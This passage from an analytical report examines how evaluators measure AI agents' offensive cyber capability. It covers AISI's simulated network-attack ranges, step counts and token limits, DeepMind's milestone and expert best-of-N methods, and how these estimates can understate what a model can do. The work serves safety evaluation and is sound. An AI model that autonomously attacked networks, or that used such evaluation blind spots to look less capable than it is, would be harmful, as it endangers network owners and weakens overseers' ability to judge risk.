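The same subtraction works for the other models. The table also shows how many runs we would expect to finish if all 32 steps were equally hard, as in the "even" task at the start of this report. A model that averages 16 steps would then have a chance of about 95.3% of completing each step, which gives a solve rate of 22%. The last row assumes that the average of 28.5 belongs to the two models that finished 6 and 7 runs.

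| Model | Average steps | Runs finished | Average steps in unfinished runs | Expected to finish if steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 | 11 | 0.8 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 2.2 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 15 | 2.5 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 18 | 4.6 of 10 |
| Best two US models, July | 28.5 | 13 of 20 | 22 | 16 of 20 |

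Although each difference is small enough to be chance, every model finished fewer runs than the even task predicts. Some steps are probably much harder than others, so runs tend to stop just before completing them. The token limit could have a similar effect by cutting off runs that were still making progress.

The averages for unfinished runs are easy to misread because, as a model improves, its best runs finish and are no longer included. Mythos Preview's unfinished runs could therefore average only 18 steps even if the model had become better at every step. A list of where each run ended would settle this, and with ten runs per model it would fit on one line.

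The solve rates are uncertain too. If two equally good models had three successes between them in ten runs each, one model would have all three about one time in five. The difference between 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 is even weaker evidence that one model is better, because equally good models would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The step counts at least add some information about the runs that failed.

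### What 16 steps meant in February

When Opus 4.6 came out, its average step count would have shown progress that the solve rate could not, because no model had yet finished the attack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. That puts Opus 4.5 at around 11 steps. Opus 4.6, released three months later, averaged about 5 more.

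A straight line through those two points reaches an average of 32 steps near the end of 2026. But an average of 32 would mean that every run finished, so the first success should come well before that. It came in April, at an average of 22. Assuming that all steps were equally hard would have given a better forecast, since under that assumption a model that averages 16 steps should already finish about one run in five.

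But the observer could not know whether a bottleneck step lay ahead. If one step shortly after the sixteenth had stopped nearly every run, the average could have stayed in the high teens for several generations of models. The step count gave the observer good reason to think that success was getting closer, but not that the next model would succeed.

Opus 4.6 may also have been able to finish occasionally already. Ten failed runs don't rule that out, and Kimi K3 later finished once with almost the same average number of steps. AISI estimates that a full-length run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so a hundred runs would have cost about $8,500. That doesn't seem like much for a government that wants to know whether a model can take over a company network. The furthest single run would also have been a more direct warning than the average, because only one run has to finish for there to be a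 first success. AISI's charts show the range between the worst and best runs, but its April post discusses only the averages.

AISI had another forward-looking measure in February, based on pass/fail scores for shorter security tasks. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February its internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Like the step count, this measure showed fast improvement but gave too low an estimate of what the next models could do.

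### Cooling Tower

AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, targets an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives its length as 7 steps. It remained unsolved for longer than The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, so completing one step, or half the steps, can't represent the same amount of progress in both.

Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower in the April tests. It got stuck in the ordinary office IT part, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it never reached the industrial part. AISI warned readers not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Its score would have been the same however well it could have done the later steps.

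In May, the newer checkpoint finished 3 of 10 runs, getting through the office network and then the industrial steps in each. Counting every step not reached in April as unsolved could have overstated how much difficulty remained, because the model may only have needed to get past one obstacle. AISI didn't say how many of the seven failed runs reached the industrial steps, so we can't tell how hard those steps were.

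The dates of the two posts make the change look slower than it was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to partner companies on 7 April, and attributes the Cooling Tower successes to the stronger version. AISI published its first results after that date, so when it reported that Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, partner companies already had a version that could. Testing an early checkpoint gives evaluators more time, but the result can be out of date by the time they publish it.

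Epoch AI's index of cyber ability uses a model's average number of steps as a percentage of the maximum. AISI had published no average for the new checkpoint on Cooling Tower, so the index left out the first successes on that test. On The Last Ones, a model that finished 30% of its runs gets 69% by this measure, because it averaged 22 steps.

Evaluators can start some runs past an early obstacle. Doing so in April would have shown whether Mythos Preview could handle the industrial steps, though not whether it could reach them unaided.

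### Step counts and token budgets

These step counts depend on the limit of 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million, so every model, including Mythos Preview, would have had a solve rate of zero under a limit of 10 million. AISI used that lower limit for most runs of several older models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens and five up to 100 million, and GPT-4o had none beyond 10 million.

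AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the final count is a lower bound on what the model could complete with more tokens. Mythos Preview's curve was still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected the model to get further with more. If the curve has been flat for a long time, a larger budget is less likely to help.

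GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Someone who stopped both models before the stall would have thought them equally good, which is why the whole curve matters. AISI adds that the curve doesn't show why a run stalls. The agent may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to keep a long job on track. These causes call for different forecasts, because a model with better memory and planning might get past the second kind of stall without knowing more about security.

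AISI has more detailed evidence on token budgets from its shorter security tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If the 32-step attack behaves similarly, there may be no natural point at which to stop raising the budget, and each equal gain will take twice as many additional tokens as the last.

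A low token limit also distorts comparisons over time, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, the length of task they can complete grows about 60% faster when AISI measures it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the limit low to make results comparable from year to year will underestimate how fast the models are improving.

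### No one defends the network

AISI cautions in each of its posts on these tests that nobody is defending the simulated networks. The networks also have little of the protective software that companies use, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. On a defended network, such actions might end a run at step 5 instead of step 16, and a more careful model could outperform one that scores higher here. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it access.

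The institute has since built harder tests, including "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with stronger security, for which it reported results in December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the institute as saying that, unlike The Last Ones, this network has "no deliberately planted route to compromise". That makes the network more realistic, but it also makes it hard to list the steps in advance and count them.

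The reported results are all pass/fail. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 in 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra, and none for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation. The Last Ones could not have given much warning of these successes, because by July the best models averaged 28.5 of its 32 steps and had little room left to improve.

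Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but still had no human or AI team responding to the attack.

A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. On Cooling Tower, an obstacle near the beginning kept Mythos Preview from reaching the later steps. On Zero Energy, the models could skip part of the beginning, so their perfect record doesn't show whether they could have completed that part. Mathur reports that AISI will test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

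## DeepMind's milestone method and its test on ten tasks

AISI's step counts show how far an agent usually gets, but not how likely it is to finish. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to estimate this likelihood for tasks an agent has never completed. They divided each task into milestones, started the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measured how often it reached the next. Multiplying these success rates gives an estimate of the solve rate.

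Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the estimate for *n* milestones as

*P*(task) = *P*(*M*₁) × *P*(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × *P*(*M*ₙ | *M*ₙ₋₁),

where *P*(*M*₂ | *M*₁) is the chance of completing the second milestone after completing the first. The product equals the solve rate only if every solution passes all the milestones in the given order.

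The evaluator also has to decide what prior work to give an agent that starts from a milestone partway through the task. DeepMind gave it a human-written correct solution, called a golden solution, up to that milestone. Højmark and colleagues instead restarted the agent from its own earlier runs that had reached the milestone.

### Why it needs fewer attempts

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each with probability 1/20, so its solve rate is 1/400. An evaluator who makes 100 full attempts has a 78% chance of seeing no success. About 95 of the attempts fail at the first milestone and give no information about the second. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the evaluator can expect about five successes at each, and the chance of seeing none at one or both is about 1%.

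The variances show how much this helps. The share of successes in 100 full attempts has variance

(1/400 × 399/400)/100 ≈ 0.0000249.

Now let *a* and *b* be the measured success rates at the two milestones. Each has mean *m* = 1/20 and variance *v* = (1/20 × 19/20)/100 = 0.000475. Since *a* and *b* are independent, the variance of their product is

Var(*ab*) = (*m*² + *v*)² − *m*⁴ = 2*m*²*v* + *v*² ≈ 0.0000026.

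This variance is about 9.6 times lower, and a simulation of ten million repetitions gave a factor of 9.5. For a solve rate of 0.25%, the standard error falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points. About 960 full attempts would be needed to get the same precision.

The comparison assumes that 100 attempts at each half of the task use as much compute as 100 full attempts. That is about right if a failed attempt keeps running until it reaches a step limit. If the evaluator can stop an attempt as soon as it fails the first milestone, full attempts use much less compute, and the variance for the same compute is only about 5 times lower.

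The advantage also depends on how the difficulty is spread over the milestones. The same calculation, with 100 attempts per milestone, gives these results for other tasks, including the even and bottleneck tasks from the start of this report:

| Task | Solve rate | Variance is lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally hard milestones | 0.25% | 9.6 |
| Eight equally hard milestones | 0.25% | 43 |
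| Sixteen equally hard milestones | 0.25% | 53 |
| Even: five steps at 30% | 0.24% | 34 |
| Bottleneck: four steps at 95%, one at 1% | 0.8% | 1.2 |

Going from eight milestones to sixteen adds little. The method hardly helps on the bottleneck task, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the one hard step.

DeepMind gave its agents only ten runs per milestone. If an agent's true success rate is 1/20 at each of two milestones, there is an 84% chance that it never succeeds at one or both of them in ten runs, which would make the plain product zero. DeepMind therefore used a Bayesian version, which starts by assuming that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If an agent fails all ten runs at a milestone, its estimated success rate there is then 1/12 instead of 0.

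### Subset simulation

Højmark and colleagues point out that the milestone method closely resembles subset simulation, a technique engineers use to estimate the probability of rare failures. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) explains the principle with coin tosses, where a rare event made up of *m* events with probability 1/2 each has probability 1/2^*m*. Simulating the rare event directly may take a long time to produce it, but the probability of each of the *m* events can be measured quickly. According to *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016), researchers first proposed the technique under this name to assess the reliability of structures, but it goes back to an older method called multilevel splitting.

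In engineering, the milestone assumption is often true by definition. A beam can't bend by ten centimetres without first bending by five, so every simulated failure passes the intermediate level. But an agent's milestones are only the evaluator's guess at how the task will go. Subset simulation also chooses its levels as it runs and uses random sampling to produce many different starting points for each one, whereas a golden solution gives the agent the same starting point every time.

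Højmark and colleagues recommended that evaluators borrow more from this field, and others have begun to apply it to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of multilevel splitting that scores a set of samples, discards the lowest, copies and varies the rest, and repeats with a higher pass mark. The method does not need milestones fixed in advance, but it needs a score that shows which failed samples are closest to success. Finding such a score for an agent's task is the problem evaluators started with. The paper also uses gradients to vary the samples, and these are probably not available when an agent is typing commands into a computer.

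### The ten tasks

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues needed tasks that agents completed often enough for full attempts to show the true solve rate. They used ten tasks, each with two to eight milestones, and each part of a task depends on the result of the one before. In one task, the agent must work out who failed to give a present at a Secret Santa exchange. In another, it follows a series of puzzles through a set of folders. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo attempted four.

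The agent submitted an answer at each milestone, and a program checked it. The researchers ran each task 100 times in full and 100 times per milestone. For every milestone after the first, they picked a random run that had passed the previous milestone and let the agent continue from there with what remained of its 30-message limit.

They then graded the full runs in two ways. With the milestones enforced, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted every correct answer in the right order. Outcome-based grading considered only the final answer.

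| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper end of interval | Full runs, milestones enforced | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent_script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| marathon_pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| fibonacci_square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| secret_santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| debugging_program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
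| scavenger_hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| freon_volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| collatz_sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| food_sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| double_then_double | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

With the milestones enforced, the solve rate was within the interval for nine of the ten tasks. The grading guaranteed that the multiplication's main assumption held, so this shows that the multiplication works under that assumption.

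When only the final answer counted, the estimate was too low on every task, and on seven of them the solve rate was above the upper end of the interval. On two of these seven, marathon_pace and collatz_sequence, it was only just above. Each solve rate comes from just 100 runs, and the standard error on these two tasks is about 4 points, so those two misses could be chance, but the other five are probably real.

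On scavenger_hunt, the estimate was 39% and the solve rate was 79%. The agent passed every milestone in order in 46 of the 100 full runs, and reached the right answer without doing so in 33 more. On freon_volume, a calculation about quantities of a refrigerant, it passed every milestone in order in 58 runs and reached the right answer another way in 33. Most of the error on both tasks therefore comes from successful runs that didn't follow the milestones.

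### Solutions the milestones miss

Sometimes the agent can complete the milestones in a different order from the one listed. In one of DeepMind's tasks, building a software product, the milestone for signing up for an online data service came before the one for installing Flask, a tool for making websites, but an agent could do either first. An agent solving a crossword could fill in the answers in almost any order.

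An agent may also skip a milestone. One subtask in the test had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps could guess the right one a twelfth of the time. Such shortcuts matter more when the intended route is hard. In the example with two milestones at 1/20, suppose an agent that fails the first milestone still completes the task 1% of the time. This raises the true solve rate from 0.25% to 1.2%, but the product of the two milestone rates remains 0.25%.

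Other solutions use an approach that the evaluator didn't expect. The researchers had assumed that an agent would solve one problem in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. In other runs, the grading program didn't record an agent's progress because the agent failed to submit an answer or used the wrong syntax. Models could also sometimes guess the output of a long program without running it.

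Newer agents also complete tasks after failing intermediate tests. *Imaging-101* (2026) tests coding agents on computational imaging, which reconstructs pictures from scientific measurements. It assesses Claude Opus 4.6 on its plan for each task, on the separate pieces of code, and on the finished program. When the plan and the pieces were both right, 5 of 7 finished programs passed, but so did 3 of 22 when both were wrong. The reported percentages imply 17 successes, and the agent had failed at least one intermediate test in 12 of them. It may have done better on some parts when it built the whole program, but an evaluator who treated passing both intermediate tests as necessary for success would have missed those 12.

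The method suits tasks that can be done in only a few ways. Another of DeepMind's tasks was to set up a Bitcoin wallet, with three milestones: download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. It is hard to think of a way to reorder or skip these steps. But any fixed list of milestones for fixing several bugs in a large program, or for building a website from scratch, will exclude many good solutions.

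An evaluator could recover some of them by letting each restarted run continue to the end of the task and grading only the final result. This would count runs that skip later milestones, but it would still miss routes that never pass through the point where the run restarted.

### Restarting from good or bad work

With the milestones enforced, the estimate missed on only one task, agent_script, in which the agent modifies a simple program, runs it, and modifies it again based on the output. The estimate was 0.1%, but the agent solved the task in 1% of full runs. When the researchers started the second milestone from a golden solution instead of the agent's own work, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

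Only 7 of the 100 runs had passed the first milestone, and the researchers judged all seven solutions poor. The estimates imply that the agent passed the second milestone in none of the 100 restarts from these solutions, but in roughly 55% of the restarts from the golden solution. The agent's measured ability at this step therefore depended heavily on the solution it started from.

The 100 restarts also reused the same seven runs, so they were much less informative than 100 separate tests. Suppose one in seven solutions to the first milestone is good enough to build on. A sample of seven would then have a (6/7)⁷, or 34%, chance of containing none of these. The interval doesn't account for this source of error, which is probably why it was so narrow.

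It is also unclear which of the two estimates, 0.1% or 4.3%, was closer to the truth. The 1% comes from a single success in 100 full runs, and its 95% interval, about 0.03% to 5.4%, includes both estimates. The case does show that the choice of starting point can change an estimate by a factor of 40.

Poor earlier work can lower an agent's chances in two ways. A badly written program is harder for anyone to modify. Some models also make more mistakes after seeing their own, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running total of numbers from a list and put false answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was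 wrong. Current agents mostly use reasoning models, so their own mistakes may distract them less than GPT-3.5-turbo's did, but a badly written program is still harder for them to modify.

### Agents that pass every part and fail the whole

There doesn't seem to be a newer test that compares the product of milestone rates with the solve rate of a 2025 or 2026 agent. One would be useful, because the ten tasks were easy and the models are now old. Nine of the tasks had solve rates of 25% or more when only the final answer counted, so an evaluator could simply have run them in full. The method is intended for solve rates of perhaps one in a thousand, and no task in the test had a rate that low.

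Related studies from 2026 suggest that the method can also err in the other direction. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a seven-stage analysis of fly behaviour, from tracking the flies in video to the final statistics. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, solved the statistical stage when tested on it alone. When it had to build the whole analysis, it failed that stage in all three trials. With correct inputs from every earlier stage, the same statistical code passed in two of the three. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent running GPT-5.4, the statistical code passed in none of the three trials with its own inputs and in one with correct inputs.

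Bad inputs can't fully explain why agents did worse in the full analysis than on single stages, because their results also fell on some stages that the researchers graded separately from the earlier ones. In the full analysis, nearly half of the model files for two of these stages had the wrong format, although the agents had the same instructions as when they did each stage alone. Horstmann and colleagues attribute such errors to the difficulty of managing a long job. Starting an agent at a milestone with a clean set of files makes the job shorter, so an evaluator who does this may overestimate the agent's chance of passing that milestone in a full run. The study doesn't test the multiplication, because no agent passed the first stage, which would have made the product zero.

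*Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated environments for agents that do scientific research, shows a similar pattern. Although the later stages are no harder on their own, accuracy falls from stage to stage because the agent has to rely on records it kept earlier.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 354 math problems that another model had divided into milestones. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved each milestone at least once in eight attempts but never solved the whole problem, even when given the list of milestones and their answers. Excluding apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%.

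These percentages overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers selected problems where a small model could solve the milestones but not the whole. One success in eight attempts is also a lenient standard, and the test of separate milestones left out the final step of combining the results, which a proper milestone estimate would include. Still, the study shows that an estimate can be far too high when the list of milestones omits something difficult. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, so multiplying the two measured rates would have given 100%, but the model failed the whole problem eight times even when given both answers.

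### Using the estimate to rule out danger

An evaluator who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous needs an upper limit on its solve rate. A developer that overestimates the rate may add unnecessary safeguards, but one that underestimates it may release a model that can do the task. In the ten-task test, the milestone method underestimated the solve rate. On agent_script, the upper end of the interval was 0.3%, but the agent got the final answer right in 3% of full runs. The researchers advised against relying on the method for critical decisions.

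A high milestone estimate is still a good reason to investigate, for example by making many more full attempts. But a low estimate is only weak evidence that the agent can't do the task, unless there is good reason to think it can't do it without following the milestones.

DeepMind's estimates can depend heavily on the method's assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-milestone task on which two early Gemini models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. From these forty failures, DeepMind calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for the solve rate. Forty failed attempts at the full task, analysed in the same Bayesian way, would give a limit of only about one in 12. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that the agent must pass all four milestones, each with a separate chance of failure.

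The result also depends on how many milestones the evaluator divides the task into. If a model fails all ten attempts at each milestone, the Bayesian estimate is 1/12 per milestone, so the estimate for the whole task is 1/144 with two milestones and 1/20,736 with four. An evaluator could make a model look safer by adding milestones, even if the model never passes any of them.

Treating failures at different milestones as independent is a strong assumption, because one cause can decide the outcome at every milestone. Suppose an agent picks a workable plan in one run out of twenty and then always succeeds, while any other plan always fails. Its real solve rate is 1/20. But if it picks a new plan each time the evaluator starts it at a milestone, it passes each of two milestones 1/20 of the time, and the estimated solve rate is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1/400. Restarting the agent from its own successful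 runs could avoid this error, because those runs would already contain the workable plan, which a golden solution might not.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues add that an upper limit on the chance of success in a single attempt is little guide to how someone who can keep trying will do. From the forty failures, they calculated how many tries an agent could make before one can no longer be confident that its chance of completing the task is below 1%, counting each attempt at a milestone as one try. The result is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if it keeps the milestones it has already passed.

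The two-milestone example shows how much keeping progress matters. With a 1/20 chance of passing each milestone per try and 60 tries, an agent that has to start over after each failure completes the task about 13% of the time. One that keeps its progress needs only two successes in 60 tries, and succeeds about 81% of the time. An agent working on a real computer can often save its files and continue from them, so the second figure may be more relevant for many dangerous tasks.

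## Expert help counted in bits

Milestones are of little use when an agent always fails at the same one. For such milestones, DeepMind had a human expert help the agent and measured how much help it needed.

DeepMind called this method expert best-of-*N*. At each turn, the model writes *N* possible messages instead of one. The evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model, and the expert reads down the list and picks the first that seems to make progress. The agent then continues from that message. Picking number *i* on the list counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help.

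### From picks to bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such answers can single out one of eight equally likely options, because 2³ = 8. In general, singling out an option with probability *w* takes −log₂(*w*) bits, so less likely options take more bits.

The method therefore needs a probability for each place on the list, and DeepMind used 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). These weights can serve as probabilities because they sum to one on an endless list. Each weight equals 1/*i* − 1/(*i* + 1), so nearly everything cancels when we add up the first *N*:

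(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/*N* − 1/(*N* + 1)) = 1 − 1/(*N* + 1).

| Expert's pick | Weight | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 3.58 |
| 5 | 1/30 | 4.91 |
| 10 | 1/110 | 6.78 |
| 16 | 1/272 | 8.09 |

Suppose a run takes three turns, and the expert picks proposals 1, 3 and 1. The help amounts to 1 + 3.58 + 1 = 5.58 bits. Multiplying the weights gives 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/48, so the agent's estimated chance of completing this part of the task alone is about 2%.

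The choice of weights is fairly arbitrary. Weights that halve at each place (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) also sum to one, but with them the sixteenth pick would take 16 bits instead of 8.

### The trivial-step argument

Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula can turn a number of bits into a solve rate. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every turn costs at least one bit, because the first pick costs one bit even if every proposal on the list would have worked.
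2. An evaluator can add trivial steps to an easy task, such as having the agent print "hello world" after it fixes a bug. Each one adds a bit and hardly changes the solve rate.
3. With enough trivial steps, the easy task costs as many bits as a hard one.
4. The two tasks then have the same number of bits but very different solve rates, so no formula can give the right solve rate for both.

For example, a hard task might consist of a single step at which the expert picks the tenth proposal, which counts as 6.78 bits. An easy task with seven obvious steps counts as 7 bits, so the method rates it as slightly harder. The totals differ because each trivial step adds a whole bit, but the evaluator can always choose a number of trivial steps that brings the totals within half a bit of each other. A formula that gave very different solve rates for 6.78 and 7 bits would be useless in practice.

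Different weights would only shift the problem to other picks. If the first pick had a weight of 0.99, obvious steps would count as almost zero bits, but all the other picks would share the remaining 1%. The second pick would count as at least 6.6 bits, even if the model had given the first two proposals almost equal probability.

The argument seems sound, and the simplest of the ten tasks from the milestone test is a nearly pure example of it. In that task, the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on through eight milestones. The agent succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%. Eight first picks in a row give 1/2⁸, which is also 0.4%, so the method probably gave this estimate because the expert had nothing to correct. The estimate for the hardest task, which the agent solved in 3% of full runs, was 0.8%, twice the estimate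 for the simplest.

The estimate also depends on how much an agent does per message. It is at most 1/32 for an agent that does a job in five messages, and at most 1/1,024 for one that does the same work in ten.

### What the correct weight would be

Højmark and colleagues also compare the method to importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. The evaluator samples from a process that produces the event more often than usual, then weights each result to correct for this. If an outcome *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in the ordinary process and *q*(*x*) in the altered one, the correct weight is *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). For an outcome that normally happens once in 1,000 tries but half the time in the altered process, the weight is 1/500. The average over many samples is then 1/2 × 1/500 = 1/1,000, which is the outcome's ordinary probability. *Failure Probability Estimation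 for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) gives the same formula.

Here, the ordinary process is the agent working alone, and the altered one is the agent with an expert. Suppose that a share *h* of the model's proposals would help at some turn, and that the expert takes the first helpful one from an endless list in random order. A helpful message that the agent would have written with probability *p* now has probability *p*/*h*. The correct weight is *p* divided by *p*/*h*, which is simply *h*. Under the same assumptions, we can calculate the average weight that DeepMind's formula gives:

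| Share of proposals that help (correct weight) | Average weight from DeepMind's formula |
|---|---|
| 99% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 0.96% |

The formula is fairly accurate on hard steps. Most of the error comes from the easy steps around them, each of which can make the result too low by a factor of two. Ten easy steps can make it too low by a factor of about 1,000. The real lists are sorted by probability, so the exact figures will differ, but the weight for a first pick is always at most 1/2.

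### Testing the method and a replacement

Højmark and colleagues ran the expert method three times on each of the ten tasks, with 16 proposals per turn. They also proposed a replacement, the expert completion ratio, in which the expert counts how many of the proposals at each turn would make progress, then continues from the best one. The share of proposals that would make progress is an estimate of that turn's success rate, the *h* above, and multiplying these rates across turns gives an estimate of the solve rate.

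| Task | Solve rate (final answer only) | Expert best-of-*N* | Expert completion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent_script | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| marathon_pace | 25% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| fibonacci_square | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| debugging_program | 40% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| secret_santa | 48% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| collatz_sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| scavenger_hunt | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| freon_volume | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
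| food_sales | 95% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| double_then_double | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

Expert best-of-*N* underestimated the solve rate on every task, usually by a factor of ten or more, even though the researchers left failed runs out of the average, which can only raise it. The estimates were also nearly useless for ranking the tasks by difficulty. Their rank correlation with the solve rates is about 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The highest estimate, 13.8% for collatz_sequence, must include at least one run of two turns or fewer, because three turns give at most 12.5%. The method may have rated this task easiest partly because the agent could finish it in so few messages.

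The expert completion ratio does much better, with a rank correlation of about 0.77. Its 98.4% on the doubling task is what we would expect if every proposal helped at all eight turns, because the calculation allows for a small chance of failure at each turn. Its estimates were still too low on eight of the ten tasks. The milestone estimates ranked the same tasks better, with a correlation of about 0.95, but they used 100 attempts per milestone instead of three runs.

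The ratio depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that a proposal the expert judges unhelpful would never have led to a solution. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of sending a helpful message at each of ten turns, and always recovers from the unhelpful ones with turns to spare. Its solve rate is 100%, but the ratio gives 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. This error should grow as agents get better at correcting their own mistakes.

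The other assumption is that all the helpful proposals at a turn are equally likely to lead to success. The expert continues only from the best one, so the estimate can also be too high. If five of ten proposals help at the first turn, and one of ten helps after the best of them, the ratio gives 5%. But if the other four lead to dead ends, the true rate is only 1%.

The replacement also takes more work, because the expert has to judge every proposal instead of stopping at the first good one. With 16 proposals at each of 20 turns, that is 320 judgments per run. If an agent can't complete a task even with an expert, DeepMind's last resort is to estimate the probability that the model would write out a golden solution. This is only a lower bound on the model's chance of success, because it covers a single way of doing the task.

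### Comparing models on one task

Bits may still be useful for ranking models on one fixed task with one expert. The test above didn't check this, because it used only one model per task. If two models take the same number of turns, the minimum of one bit per turn adds the same amount to both totals, and the difference comes from the picks. Suppose that over 20 turns one model needs 24 bits and another needs 45. The first needed 4 bits above the minimum and the second needed 25. An evaluator could track the bits above the minimum over successive models while none of them can yet solve the task alone, though neither this number nor the total gives a solve rate.

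This comparison only works if the expert judges every model by the same standard. If one expert accepts the first proposal and another waits for the third, the measured help rises by 2.58 bits and the implied probability falls by a factor of six. If they differ like this on four turns, the implied probabilities differ by a factor of about 1,300.

There doesn't seem to be a study in which several experts choose from the same lists, but people often disagree when they judge an agent's work in other ways. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science marked the step that caused a run to fail. Two people marking the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports much higher agreement on several labels for failed runs, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but both annotators reviewed the same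 draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may partly explain their agreement.

Judging whether the next message helps may be easier than finding the cause of a failure in a long run. An evaluator could check this by having a second expert make the same judgments without seeing the first expert's. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) includes such a blind review in its guidelines for judging whether each step of an agent's run advances a subgoal.

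### Counting human interventions

Another way to measure help is to count how often a person steps in when the agent gets stuck. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o alone and with human help on 33 tasks in which an agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable machine. The helper gave the agent one subtask at a time, read its report, and decided what to ask for next.

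| Tasks | Solve rate alone | Success rate with help |
|---|---|---|
| 22 basic exercises | 27% | 59% |
| 11 based on known flaws in real software | 9% | 73% |
| All 33 | 21% | 64% |

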